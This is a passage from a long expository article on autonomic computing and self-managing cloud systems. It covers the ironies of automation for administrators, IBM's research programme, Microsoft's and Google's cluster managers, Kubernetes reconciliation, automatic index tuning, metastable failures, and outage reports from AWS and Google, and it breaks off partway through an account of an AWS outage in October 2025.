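Having operators watch the automatic system does not solve this. Vigilance experiments had shown that when little happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't help much, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Even an attentive operator cannot check each decision of a computer that works faster and uses more measurements than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the result looks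 acceptable, and *The ironies of human factors* (2025) notes that an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for.

When people have to take over, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

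Suppose a team of administrators handles 100 incidents a year. Ninety are routine and take 20 minutes each, and ten are hard and take three hours each, so each kind takes 30 hours in total. An autonomic manager that handles all the routine incidents halves the team's work, but leaves it only ten incidents a year to practice on. If the lack of practice makes the hard incidents take twice as long, the team is back to 60 hours of work, and customers wait six hours for a repair that used to take three.

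Parts of Bainbridge's argument fit computer centres poorly. Administrators don't need manual dexterity, and they can often restart a faulty program within seconds. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, which is close to the reasoning behind microreboots. The IBM researchers also rarely saw anyone sitting in front of a status screen, so automation could do little to reduce vigilance. Her point about the loss of practice applies better, as does her warning that automatic control can camouflage a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. For example, if a new release runs every query twice, an autonomic manager can hide the fault by continually adding servers.

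### Simpler screens and gradual trust

IBM's answer was to make systems easier to use and to hand over control in stages. ESJ's *IBM's Morris Speaks on Autonomic Computing* (2002) quotes Robert Morris of IBM promising "a massive simplification" for users, even as the systems took on more complex tasks. Barrett and colleagues suggested a staged handover much like IBM's maturity levels, starting with systems that make recommendations. UMBC ebiquity's *Establishing a Flexible Balance Between Humans and Autonomic Managers* (2004) announced a talk on an IBM console that let people delegate work to autonomic managers, oversee it and take back control.

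Better screens help with ordinary work. IBM's WebSphere, a product for running web applications, once had different consoles for different editions and types of machine. Barrett and colleagues welcomed the single console that replaced them, because administrators could see all their applications and servers together. But Bainbridge had warned that a display ideal for normal conditions can hide the start of abnormal ones. She also wondered whether operators would learn less about a plant if its display were so clear that they never had to think. The IBM researchers likewise wanted more than a simple summary, because they thought that in a crisis administrators might need any level of detail about a system's inner workings, including parts that designers usually hide as irrelevant.

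Building trust gradually has a different weakness, since administrators who only approve recommendations get little practice at working out the answer themselves. Checking advice also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and then also had to check the computer's.

A run of good advice is also weak evidence about rare failures. If a manager is wrong in one case out of a hundred, the chance that it gets through a hundred cases without a mistake is

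0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An administrator who hands over control after such a run may be trusting a manager that will make a mistake within months. The most important cases may not have come up during the run. People also watch the system less closely the longer it runs well.

Automation can also help in a crisis. In another study that Bainbridge describes, pilots planned further ahead during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was on, probably because it freed them to think. The case for automation therefore depends on what it leaves people to do and whether they have practised it. Bainbridge recommended that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, failing that, train on a simulator. Since no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, she wanted them to learn general strategies instead of fixed responses. Administrators' rehearsals already provided some of this practice,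 and Barrett and colleagues expected rehearsals to become more important with self-management. However, they based their advice on watching people run conventional systems and had not tested it with staff who supervised self-managing ones.

Administrators were reluctant to give up control. Enterprise Management Associates' *Practical Autonomic Computing* (2006), a white paper prepared for IBM, called them "notoriously cautious" about systems that act on their own, "and rightly so", because they would have to fix whatever went wrong. It advised companies to let administrators help choose and test autonomic products.

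### Counting a decade of papers

In June 2011 Kephart assessed the field in a keynote at its main conference. He used Publish or Perish, a program that collects citation counts from Google Scholar, to search for "autonomic computing" and the name of the conference. He took the thousand most-cited results, cleaned up the data and sorted the papers by year and theme, using categories from his 2003 article with Chess.

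According to Kephart's slides for IBM, researchers had by then published over 8,000 papers on autonomic computing, and nearly 200 conferences and workshops were soliciting papers on it. Of the four properties, researchers had concentrated on self-optimisation, and Kephart called for more work on configuration, healing and protection. Studies of whole systems were increasing, but he found little new theory and few prototypes that combined several abilities. He wrote "BAD!" next to his finding that research on how people interact with these systems, which had never been common, "became extinct in 2006" in his sample.

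Kephart linked the neglect of the other three properties to a lack of benchmarks. David Patterson, who led the recovery project at Berkeley, had warned that benchmarks drive innovation and that nearly all measured performance. Engineers could prove on a standard test that they had made a server faster, but not that they had made it better at healing. Some researchers tried to fill the gap. Brown and Hellerstein published on benchmarks for autonomic abilities in 2004, and Brown and Keller proposed a way to measure the complexity of configuring a system in 2005. In *Evaluation issues in Autonomic Computing*, McCann and Huebscher proposed measures for comparing systems described as autonomic, including robustness, sensitivity and how well a system stabilises after a change.

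By 2011 most of this work had stalled. One difficulty is that a benchmark for self-healing needs a representative set of faults, which Candea and colleagues also lacked in their microreboot tests. The benchmark also has to account for human help, because a system that recovers in a minute by itself is more self-managing than one that needs an expert's advice to recover as quickly.

Kephart's count is a rough guide. It covers about an eighth of the papers, and a topic with few researchers gets few citations, so it can drop out of the top thousand while people are still working on it. The search also missed relevant work that did not use the name "autonomic computing". Kephart sorted the papers alone, using themes from his own article, which accounted for 2,595 of the sample's 29,999 citations, while the median paper had 11. The Almaden group continued its work after 2006. Kandogan, Maglio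 and colleagues studied how administrators write and maintain their own tools in *Scripting Practices in Complex Systems Management*, and in 2010 Haber was finishing a book with his colleagues.

"Extinct" is therefore too strong, but the neglect was probably real. In 2005, before he made the count, Kephart described human interaction as little studied. The count also shows only what researchers worked on, and a popular topic may have produced few systems that anyone used.

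A year earlier, in *Fulfilling the Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2010), Simon Dobson, Roy Sterritt, Paddy Nixon and Mike Hinchey had credited researchers with many impressive achievements but considered the original vision unfulfilled. They called for a comprehensive approach to engineering whole systems. Kephart was more cheerful, declaring the field "alive and well", but he too thought the largest gaps were at the level of the whole system.

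### Complexity moved into the manager

Self-management may move complexity instead of removing it, as Horn partly conceded in 2001. Suppose the shop's product search is slow. Without self-management, an administrator examines the search program and its database. If each has a manager, and a third manager directs those two, the administrator has five programs to examine, along with the managers' policies and recent decisions. Barrett and colleagues expected these extra levels to make it difficult to design a general procedure for finding faults, because every level affects how a component behaves.

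*Scientific American*'s *Autonomic Computing* (2002) reported that Patterson had a related worry about systems that hide their complex operations from the people who run them. He wanted a computer like the one on the starship Enterprise, which engineers could still open up and understand, not another HAL 9000, the fictional computer that people could stop only by pulling the plug. His group built an e-mail system that records all activity and every change to its settings, so an administrator who accidentally deletes a mailbox can undo the mistake.

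Hiding complexity often works, though. Haber pointed out in the USENIX talk that computing has always advanced by letting people ignore details, provided that the hidden part is either completely reliable or at least partly transparent. He compared this with passenger jets, which carried a flight engineer until the 1980s, when newer models automated most of the job. But companies' computer systems vary much more than aircraft of the same model, and change much faster.

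This suggests that it matters who has to deal with the complexity. A database maker can build automatic tuning once for thousands of customers and employ specialists who understand it. If each company has to supply an autonomic manager with its own symptoms, models and policies, much of the difficulty stays with the company's own staff. Haber's impression in 2010 was that automation had allowed systems to grow more complicated and had "only just kept pace" with them. He offered no measurements, but if he was right, administrators would have seen little relief even though their tools kept improving.

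### What IBM sold

Enterprise Management Associates counted more than 450 self-managing features in over 70 IBM products by January 2006. Datamation reported 475 features in 75 products at about the same time.

These totals do not show how far the products managed themselves. One of the best-known tools, the Log and Trace Analyzer, displayed events from different programs' logs together so that an administrator could trace a fault across several systems, but the administrator still had to decide what to do about it. The white paper says the tool cut troubleshooting time by 80% at some of IBM's service locations, but not how many locations or how the reduction was measured. IBM had also begun some of the work before its 2001 proposal. Its project to make the DB2 database manage itself dates from early 2000, and a tutorial by IBM (2004) traces one part, which recommends indexes to speed up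 searches, to a 1998 prototype.

Guy Lohman, who managed autonomic computing research at Almaden, told Datamation he most feared that customers would remember hearing the same presentation four years earlier and ask where the solution was. In 2010 Haber said that IBM was still not selling any "autonomic systems", although it had improved and automated many parts of its software. Customers got self-management as features in products they already used.

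In his 2011 slides, Kephart also described a trend that the field had not anticipated. Companies such as Google, Amazon and Facebook could run highly standardised machines, which avoided much of the variety that IBM had set out to manage. Other companies were starting to rent computing from cloud providers, so fewer of them would have to manage it themselves. Kephart thought this might shift the burden of autonomic computing to the providers, who needed to keep costs low and would find outages "more embarrassing and costly".

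## Self-management in large cloud systems, 2007 to 2025

When Kephart gave his 2011 talk, Microsoft's search engine had run on automatically managed computers since 2004, and Google had used a similar system, Borg, for about as long. Neither company called this autonomic computing. In *Autopilot*, a 2007 account of the Microsoft system of the same name, Isard called the goals of autonomic computing "more ambitious" than Microsoft's because researchers in that field wanted software to control most configuration policy. At Microsoft, people still decided which computers should run which programs and what counted as a failure, and Autopilot automated the resulting work.

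### Reboot, reinstall or replace

Autopilot managed clusters of up to tens of thousands of computers. Small programs called watchdogs each tested one thing, such as whether the disk was sound or the right software was running. If any watchdog reported an error, a central program called the Device Manager marked the whole computer as failed and chose whether to do nothing, reboot it, reinstall its operating system, or replace it. It might do nothing if the computer had no earlier errors, in case the fault was temporary. Repeated errors led to stronger responses, and a fatal disk error led straight to replacement. A repaired computer stayed on probation until it had run without errors for long enough. Every week or two, technicians replaced dead machines with spares, which Autopilot detected and set up automatically.

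Autopilot can repair a computer without diagnosing the fault. Some of Microsoft's computers would stop detecting half their memory until they were rebooted, so engineers added a watchdog that checked for this symptom. Isard credits the general approach to recovery-oriented computing, the Berkeley and Stanford project behind microreboots. Autopilot's version is cruder because it treats the whole computer as failed, without identifying which program caused the fault.

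New software goes through the same process. Autopilot installs it on a limited share of the computers at a time, perhaps 30%, and puts them on probation. If too few become healthy before a deadline, it restores the old version on every computer of that type. Staff start an update with one command and often leave it to run overnight. Autopilot handles changes to settings the same way, so it can also reverse a typing mistake if a watchdog notices the effect, but a program that quickly returns wrong prices could still pass probation.

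The Device Manager also limits how many computers can be under repair at once, so that a faulty watchdog can't reboot an entire cluster. Isard also warned that an overloaded computer can look like a broken one. If Autopilot removes it, the others have more work and may soon look broken too. A reversed scaling rule would cause the same positive feedback.

Microsoft's most efficient services needed one operations employee for many thousands of computers, with support during office hours instead of around the clock. As of 2007, Isard, who helped design parts of Autopilot, knew of no major customer-facing outage that Microsoft could attribute directly to it.

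### How Borg moves work between machines

Borg has more freedom to decide where programs run than Autopilot's first version, in which people assigned each computer a fixed role. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes groups of machines called cells, with a median size of about 10,000 machines. A Google engineer submits a job of one or more identical tasks, and Borg finds machines with room for them.

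Borg's central controller contacts an agent on every machine every few seconds. Borg restarts a task that fails its health check, and if a machine fails to answer several calls, Borg starts its tasks on other machines. It also moves healthy tasks to make room for more important ones or to empty a machine for maintenance. It usually does this by killing the task and restarting it on another machine, which typically takes about 25 seconds, most of it spent installing software.

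A machine may stop responding only because the network between it and the controller has failed. Its tasks are then still running, and Borg will start duplicates on other machines. When contact returns, Borg kills the original tasks it has already replaced. If a large part of a cell stops responding at once, Borg cannot distinguish a mass failure from a network fault, so it limits how fast it reschedules tasks. Tasks also keep running when the controller fails, although nobody can submit new jobs until it recovers. According to Verma and colleagues, one engineer could look after a few tens of thousands of machines with these arrangements.

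### Six copies, two of them lost

Google's engineers drew on Borg when they designed Kubernetes. The four-server shop example uses the formula from Kubernetes' autoscaler. The system's central mechanism is reconciliation, in which a person declares a desired state and programs called controllers compare it with the observed state and act to reduce any difference. The official documentation page *Controllers* compares this to a thermostat.

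Suppose the shop runs six copies of its search program, two of them on a machine that dies:

1. The administrator has already declared that there should be six copies, and Kubernetes has stored that number.
2. A controller counts six running copies. The difference is zero, so it does nothing.
3. The machine dies and stops reporting. After a waiting period Kubernetes gives up on its two copies, and the controller counts four.
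4. The difference is now 6 − 4 = 2, so the controller requests two more copies.
5. A separate program, the scheduler, chooses a machine with enough room for each new copy, and the agent on that machine starts it.
6. The controller counts six again and makes no further change.

LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?* explains that the controller creates the replacements but doesn't decide where they run. Nobody had to write a separate rule for dead machines, because the same subtraction would also replace two copies that had crashed or that an administrator had deleted by mistake. If the controller crashes halfway through, its successor can count the copies again.

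The shop may also be running the autoscaler with its 60% target. If six copies were each 60% busy and two are lost, the remaining four have to run at 90%. Applying the formula to all six would then give 6 × 90 / 60 = 9 copies, which is too many because another controller is already replacing the lost two. The autoscaler avoids this by counting copies that aren't reporting as idle, which brings the average back to 60%. Kubernetes relies on many small controllers like these, so their designers have to consider how they overlap.

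Kubernetes is designed without the assumption, common in early descriptions of self-management, that a system will settle once it reaches its goal. A cluster may never become stable, which is acceptable as long as the controllers keep running and can make useful changes. The method has also spread to harder cases than web servers. In Arslan's *The feedback loops behind Kubernetes*, an engineer at the database company PlanetScale describes using such controllers to run live databases.

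### Why a number of copies is a modest goal

A declared state is a goal in the sense IBM's researchers used the word, since it specifies a result and leaves the steps to software. But it describes the system's makeup, whereas Kephart and Chess wanted people to set objectives for the service. Like the autoscaler's 60% target, "six copies" is only a proxy for fast searches, and somebody still has to work out how many copies are needed to respond in two seconds.

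A controller this limited doesn't need the performance model or the values that a utility function requires, and an administrator can use subtraction to predict what it will do.

The missing values matter when machines run short. Two jobs might each declare six copies when there is room for ten, and the declarations, like IBM's goals, don't specify how to divide that room. Borg handles this with priorities, which determine whose tasks it may kill, and quotas, which limit how much each team can request. Priorities rank jobs but don't measure how much more one is worth than another. Borg may therefore kill a less important job's only task to start a more important job's sixth, even if the sixth adds very little. The arbiter in IBM's Unity prototype could compare what each job would lose. In his 2011 slides for IBM, Kephart still listed proving that utility functions work "on a grand scale"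 as future work.

### Google's automatic memory limits

One of Google's systems came close to using a utility function. Anyone who submits a job to Borg must set limits on the memory and processor time that each task may use. A task that exceeds its memory limit may be killed, so people reserve more than they need, and other important jobs cannot use those reserved resources. Google charges teams for what they reserve, but this has only a limited effect because teams would rather pay a large internal bill than have a service fail.

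*Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes software, unrelated to Microsoft's system of the same name, that sets the limits automatically. The simpler of its two methods weights past memory readings by age, so that a reading counts half as much after 48 hours. It then takes a high value from this history, such as the peak, and adds a margin of 10–15%.

The other method, which uses machine learning, gives every possible limit L a cost:

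cost(L) = wₒ × (readings above L) + wᵤ × (readings below L) + penalty for changing the limit

Readings above the limit represent delayed or lost requests, and readings below it represent machines that Google has bought and left partly idle. Suppose a task's last 100 readings were 4 GB on 70 occasions, 6 GB on 25 and 10 GB on five. With wᵤ = 1 and no penalty, the costs are:

| Limit | Readings above | Readings below | Cost if wₒ = 10 | Cost if wₒ = 4 |
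|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GB | 30 | 0 | 300 | 120 |
| 6 GB | 5 | 70 | 120 | **90** |
| 10 GB | 0 | 95 | **95** | 95 |

Autopilot reserves 10 GB if exceeding the limit matters ten times as much as wasting memory, but 6 GB is better if it matters only four times as much. If the limit is already 10 GB and any change adds a penalty of 10, however, moving to 6 GB would bring the total penalty to 100, so Autopilot keeps the current limit. Autopilot penalises changes because a task with a new limit may no longer fit on its machine, and Borg may have to evict it or its neighbours.

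The real system also smooths the readings over time. It runs many simple versions of this calculation, which differ in how quickly they forget old readings and how much margin they add, and picks the version that would have worked best for that job. Autopilot can usually work out afterwards how well any limit would have worked from its record of the task's memory use, so it has little need for the random experiments that made IBM's first reinforcement learner risky. Google's engineers tune the weights on saved records, manually examine the jobs with the worst results, and give those jobs more influence in the next round. Kephart and Walsh had wanted people to state how much they valued different outcomes. At Google, a few specialists do this for thousands of colleagues, most of whom never see the weights.

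To measure the results, Rzadca and colleagues sampled 20,000 jobs, 5,000 for each way of setting limits. Manual limits come in two kinds. Borg kills a task as soon as it exceeds a hard limit, but lets it exceed a soft one unless the machine is running out of memory. Autopilot uses soft limits. A "bad day" in this table is a day on which a job lost at least five tasks, or a seventh of its tasks if that was more, because they ran out of memory:

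| How the limit was set | Reserved memory left unused | Out-of-memory failures per task per day | Bad days in a month, all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, hard limit | 60% | 0.069 | 807 |
| By hand, soft limit | 46% | 0.019 | 994 |
| Autopilot, simpler method | 31% | 0.002 | 131 |
| Autopilot, machine learning | 23% | 0.013 | 98 |

Both automatic methods wasted less memory and had fewer failures than people did. The machine-learning method allowed more failures than the simpler one, but spread them so they seldom disrupted a whole job. Rzadca and colleagues intended this, since a job with many tasks can lose one without its users noticing.

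The four groups differed to begin with. Owners had mostly chosen whether to use Autopilot, and some may have kept manual limits because their jobs were hard to predict. A randomised trial on large, important jobs was impractical because it would have needed each owner's consent, so the researchers also followed 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot in the same month. Average unused memory fell from 75% in the month before to 20% in the month after. The total memory wasted fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162, and the number of days on which a job had at least one out-of-memory failure fell from 348 to 48. This is stronger evidence because it compares each job with itself, though it leaves out any job whose switch failed.

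Part of Autopilot's advantage is that it adjusts limits more often than people do. People made 334 changes in a month across 10,000 jobs with manual limits. Autopilot changed limits a few hundred times as often per job, although it left a job's limit unchanged on about 70% of days. At half an hour each, the 334 manual changes took about a month of one person's working time.

Google introduced Autopilot in stages, as Ganek and Corbi had advised in 2003, but with tests that their scheme lacked. A new method must first do well on saved records. It then makes recommendations that nobody acts on, controls a small share of jobs in a trial, and finally spreads one cluster at a time. Job owners who had not switched to Autopilot could see on their usual dashboard what it would have done. By 2020, Autopilot managed over 48% of the resources in use across Google's machines.

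### Indexes that a database tests on itself

A database index works like the one at the back of a book. If the shop stores ten million orders in the sequence they arrived, finding one customer's orders may mean reading all ten million. An index sorted by customer lets the database find them directly, but the database has to update the index with every new order. Choosing indexes therefore means weighing faster searches against slower changes for every kind of query the shop uses.

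Microsoft's cloud database service, Azure SQL Database, recommends indexes and can also create and remove them itself. *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das, Grbic et al., 2019) reported that the service made recommendations for every database, applied them automatically for a large fraction, and had significantly improved hundreds of thousands of databases. Nanda's *Autonomous Indexing* (2019) describes a similar feature that Oracle launched the same year.

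The difficulty is predicting a new index's effect. Index-tuning programs usually have the database estimate how much work a query would take with a given index. Those estimates can be badly wrong, and a new index may make a query slower. *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* (Wu, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) still described this as a serious problem for services such as Azure's.

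Azure therefore tests each new index, using the history of query performance that the database already keeps. According to *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018), the service creates the index, compares the processor time that queries use before and after for up to three days, and drops the index if they get worse. According to Microsoft's explanation, quoted in Brent Ozar Unlimited's *Performance Tuning* (2019), the service also reverses a change that brings no significant improvement. Checking takes longest when the affected queries seldom run.

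A little statistics shows why rare queries take so long. Microsoft describes using Welch's t-test in a neighbouring feature, automatic plan correction, which watches for queries that slow down after the database changes its way of running them. The test divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference:

t = (m₂ − m₁) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average time, s is the spread of the times and n is the number of runs, each measured before and after the change. Suppose a query runs once an hour and its average rises from 100 to 115 milliseconds, while the spread stays at 30 milliseconds. With 24 runs before and 24 after, t is 15 / √75, or about 1.7, which could easily arise by chance. With 72 runs before and 72 after, t is 15 / √25 = 3, which would be unusual if nothing had changed. Plan correction repeats its check as more runs accumulate. Microsoft now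 turns this test on by default in Azure SQL Database and SQL Server 2025.

Indexes suit this approach unusually well because dropping one leaves the customer's data unchanged, so a mistake only slows some queries for a few days. The comparison can still mislead if something else changes in the meantime, for instance if a sale begins on the second day and customers start placing much larger orders. The owner also doesn't tell the service which queries matter most, so it treats a reduction in processor time as an improvement whether the query serves a waiting customer or a report that isn't needed for days.

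### The four properties, compared with practice

Self-optimisation went furthest, as it had in research, and is routine well beyond the companies that invented these systems. *Autoscaling at Scale* (Larsen, 2020) reported that the fashion retailer Zalando ran more than 4,000 services, over 85% of them on Kubernetes, and that its larger clusters varied between 50 and 350 machines in a day. At Google, Bashir, Deng and colleagues (*Take it to the Limit*, 2021) raised machines' usable processor capacity by 10–16% by predicting when tasks would leave part of their reservations unused. Each of these loops improves one quantity, whereas Horn had wanted systems to optimise all their layers together. Google's Autopilot doesn't even share what it learns between jobs.

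Self-healing became routine in the form of restarting, replacing and undoing. Kephart and Chess had imagined a system that would trace a fault to one module and send its developer a report, but Microsoft's and Google's management software mostly works without identifying the cause. One Google team blamed Autopilot when its job kept running out of memory, and took a few weeks to discover that its own program was occasionally writing to the wrong part of memory. In another case, a new release leaked memory, and an engineer raised the memory limit two hours after the first alarm. Rzadca and colleagues think Autopilot would have raised it sooner and given the staff more time to find the leak, but the earlier increase would probably also have given them less reason to look. Bainbridge had warned that automation could hide faults in this way.

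Self-configuration removed most of the physical work, but people still have to describe what they want. In a Microsoft data centre, somebody plugs a new machine into the right slot and Autopilot installs everything else. By 2015 Google's engineers had accumulated tens of millions of lines of configuration for Borg, including tens of thousands of files longer than 1,000 lines. That is far more than the few business policies from which components were meant to set themselves up. The negotiating components proposed in 2003 are also absent, since a central scheduler assigns each task to a machine without negotiation.

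For self-protection, cloud systems have many routine defences against failures that spread. They limit the pace of repairs, place copies of a program on different racks and power supplies, and keep cells independent of one another, although major outages have still occurred. Protection against attackers stayed much narrower. Borg moves tasks off machines that need security updates, but this does not detect intruders. Microsoft's designers assumed that inconsistent behaviour by computers in their data centres was more likely to come from a bug than from a hijacked program.

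### What one owner could require

Microsoft had the uniformity that Kephart saw as an advantage of the cloud companies. It bought computers by the rack, built to a few standard specifications, so a repair that worked on one would probably work on thousands.

Identical hardware helps, but Borg can manage machines that differ in size, processor and storage, and it hides most of these differences from its users. Google standardised the connection between programs and Borg. Every machine runs the same agent, and almost every task has a built-in web page that reports its health. IBM had tried to get the same result by persuading its competitors to agree on standard sensors and effectors. Google could require a standard connection because it owned both sides.

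An owner can also require programs to survive being killed. Converting old applications was hard, and Isard called it a "luxury" that Microsoft could begin with new ones, most of them written to Autopilot's rules. Google's Borg kills and restarts Google's own tasks when it needs their space, but it moves outside customers' virtual machines while they are running, because a customer's software might not recover from being killed.

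Because Google owns the machines, it also decides in advance whose job has priority when two teams want the same ones, so the teams' software doesn't have to negotiate. IBM's researchers had designed their negotiations partly for systems that belonged to different companies, where nobody could impose such a decision.

Those conditions don't hold everywhere. In *Autonomic Computing Rebooted*, Parashar (2025) argues that the field must adapt to scientific and emergency work that combines sensors, laboratory instruments, networks, cloud services and supercomputers. A flood forecast, for example, might need river gauges, a weather model and supercomputer time from different organisations within the hour. Parashar expects language models and AI agents to help manage these combined systems, but warns that they would bring their own security, trust and accountability problems.

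## Outages caused by self-managing systems, 2011 to 2025

Cloud systems constantly restart, replace and reconfigure their own parts, and customers rarely notice. Occasionally this automation starts or prolongs an outage, and the operators' incident reports explain in detail how it happened. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, promises a public report only after a failure with broad and significant effects on customers. Operators don't publish reports on routine repairs, such as software replacing a failed disk overnight, so the reports don't show how many failures automation prevents.

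### Storage volumes that all searched at once

AWS rents out virtual machines with virtual disks, which it calls volumes, and keeps copies of each volume on more than one storage server. If a server loses contact with the server holding the other copy of a volume, it treats that server as failed and searches for another with free space for a new copy. The search normally takes milliseconds. Customers can't use the volume until the system has selected the main copy.

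At 12:47 a.m. Pacific time on 21 April 2011, engineers were upgrading the storage network in one availability zone, a part of an AWS region that is meant to fail independently of the others. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011), they mistakenly sent traffic to a low-capacity backup network, and many storage servers lost contact with the servers holding copies of their data. When the engineers reversed the change, these servers all began searching for space to make new copies. They quickly used up the free space, and those that had found none kept searching, which left about 13% of the zone's volumes stuck.

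Each server responded correctly given the information it had. A volume with only one copy is at risk, and a storage server, like Borg's controller, can't distinguish a failed partner from a broken network. The rule worked well for a few failures at a time, but not when thousands of searches ran through a full cluster at once.

Requests to create new volumes in the full cluster waited a long time and tied up a control program that served the whole region, so customers in healthy zones got errors too. A rare bug also made storage servers crash when they closed many connections at once. Each crash left more volumes needing a new copy, and another 5% of the zone's volumes got stuck this way.

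To regain control, staff blocked the creation of volumes in the zone at 2:40 a.m., began cutting the zone's storage off from the regional control program at 8:20, and found a way to stop the pointless searching at 11:30. The cluster still had no free space. AWS did not want to reuse failed servers that might hold the last good copy of a customer's data, so staff had to physically move spare servers from elsewhere in the region. The block on searching then made it hard for the old servers to find the new ones.

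By the middle of the next day, AWS had restored all but 2.2% of the zone's volumes, but it never recovered 0.07% of them in a consistent state. At its peak, the outage affected 45% of the hosted databases that relied only on this zone. Almost four days passed between the first reported errors and Amazon's announcement that all hosted databases were running again, according to InfoQ's *Amazon EC2 Outage Explained and Lessons Learned* (2011).

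### Overload that outlasts its cause

The searching continued after engineers had repaired the network. Bronson and colleagues named this kind of outage a metastable failure and gave a general framework for it in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), using examples from Facebook. A trigger temporarily overloads a system, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone.

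Repeated requests are the simplest such loop. Suppose the shop's search server can process 100 requests a second and customers normally send 80. If a customer's program gets no reply within one second, it sends the request again, up to two more times, and it ignores late replies. The example assumes that every attempt takes the server the same amount of work, and that the server handles attempts in order of arrival, has unlimited room for waiting requests, and can't tell when a customer has stopped waiting.

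A short fault stops the server until 300 requests are waiting. Without repeats, the server would clear 20 more requests a second than arrive and would catch up in 15 seconds. But a new request now has to wait three seconds, and in that time its sender makes two more attempts. The load becomes

80 × 3 = 240

requests a second. The server processes 100 of them, so the queue grows by 140 every second, and the replies come too late for anyone to use. The fault is over, demand is normal, the server is working flat out, and nobody gets a search result.

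Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, derived a limit below which this can't happen. The limit is the normal capacity divided by the largest possible amplification, here 100 / 3, or about 33 new requests a second. Below that, the server recovers from any temporary overload. Between 33 and 100 it is vulnerable, meaning it runs well until a large enough trigger occurs. If overload also halved the server's capacity, for example because a long queue filled its memory, the limit would fall to about 17. Operators knowingly run systems in the vulnerable range because staying below the limit would leave most of their hardware idle.

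Turning customers away, known as load shedding, breaks the loop. Suppose the operators admit 30 new requests a second and refuse the other 50, and customers' programs do not repeat a refused request. Even if each admitted request arrives three times, the load is only 90, and the queue shrinks by 10 a second. Once the wait drops below one second, first attempts succeed, the repeats stop and the load falls to 30. The operators can then gradually admit more requests until they are accepting all 80 a second. Refusing only ten requests a second at the start might not work, because the remaining 70 could still produce a load of 210.

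Speed also matters because after ten minutes of growth the queue holds about 84,000 requests, which would take more than two hours to clear at 10 a second. A restart discards the whole queue at once, but it may not be enough on its own because customers who were still waiting will immediately resend their requests.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, say load shedding treats the symptom. In their simulation, a server with a capacity of 35 requests per step and a normal load of 30 never recovered from a large enough surge. Their preferred cure is to process first attempts before repeats. On the shop's server, the 80 first attempts would then fit within the capacity of 100 and get prompt replies, so nobody would need to repeat them. Making customers' programs wait longer after each failed attempt also works, but customers then get their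 replies later.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including one they studied from inside Twitter. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the failures. Engineers' mistakes and undetected bugs triggered about 45%, and surges in load about 35%; some failures had several triggers. Operators shed load directly in over 55% of cases. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours. At least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable, including the one in April 2011. Some of these classifications are judgement calls, because several reports were unclear about whether a feedback loop was involved.

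Brooker (2021) thought the 2021 study overstated the novelty of metastable failures, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. Predicting these failures in a particular service is still difficult. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) combine queueing models, simulators and service emulators to estimate when a service becomes vulnerable.

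Metastable failures can take forms other than a flood of requests. Farahbakhsh and colleagues obtained an internal report from a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, where a software manager was supposed to keep a minimum number of servers awake. If a server missed its regular "I am alive" message, the manager put it to sleep and woke another. After several servers crashed, the rest became so busy that they missed their messages too. The manager put them to sleep immediately, but their replacements took longer to wake and were then overloaded as well. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

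A missed message is a reasonable sign of a crash, so the manager's rule was sound for the failures its designers had in mind. Farahbakhsh and colleagues changed the rule so that the manager wakes the replacement first and sends the sleep command only after the replacement has had time to start. They proved that this version settles into a stable state under simplifying assumptions, such as that overload ends as soon as enough servers are awake.

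### Maintenance software that stopped a network

On 2 June 2019, Google's maintenance software caused an outage by stopping programs that control the company's network. When part of a data centre needs maintenance, Google's automation first moves or stops the programs running there, according to a label each program carries. Google Cloud (2019) blamed the outage on two wrong settings, both normally harmless, and a bug. The network control programs were labelled "stop", and the clusters they ran in were eligible for a rare type of maintenance. The bug allowed the maintenance software to stop several clusters at once, even if they were in different places.

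At 11:45 a.m. Pacific time, maintenance began at one Google location. The automation listed what to stop there, and the list included clusters that also ran network control programs at other locations. It stopped all of those programs, including the ones elsewhere. The automation was designed to stop programs before maintenance, and it followed their labels exactly. Google ran several copies of the control software so that no single failure could disable it. Separate copies protect well against independent failures, but here one program could stop all of them.

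The network was designed to keep running on its last known routes if it lost its controllers, and it did so for a few minutes before the routes disappeared. Treynor Sloss (2019) reported in *An update on Sunday's service disruption* that the affected regions lost more than half their network capacity. YouTube's views fell by 2.5% for an hour, traffic to Google's cloud storage fell by 30%, and about 1% of active Gmail users had problems. Customers' virtual machines in four cloud regions were unreachable.

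Google's engineers got an alert within two minutes, but their diagnostic tools shared the congested network with other traffic, and some staff travelled to secure sites built for such emergencies. At 1:01 p.m. they identified the cause and halted the maintenance software. This prevented further damage, but the control programs had lost their configuration data when they stopped, so engineers had to rebuild and redistribute it. Capacity began to return at 3:19 p.m., and full service resumed at 4:10, almost four and a half hours after the outage started. In three regions, engineers also had to manually release the private-network service from a protective state that guards its connections against incorrect changes.

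### A race between two address plans

The October 2025 outage started in DynamoDB, a database service that many of AWS's other services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory, which turns a service's name into numerical addresses. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region to receive requests and distribute them among servers. Their capacity changes constantly, so software keeps the addresses up to date.

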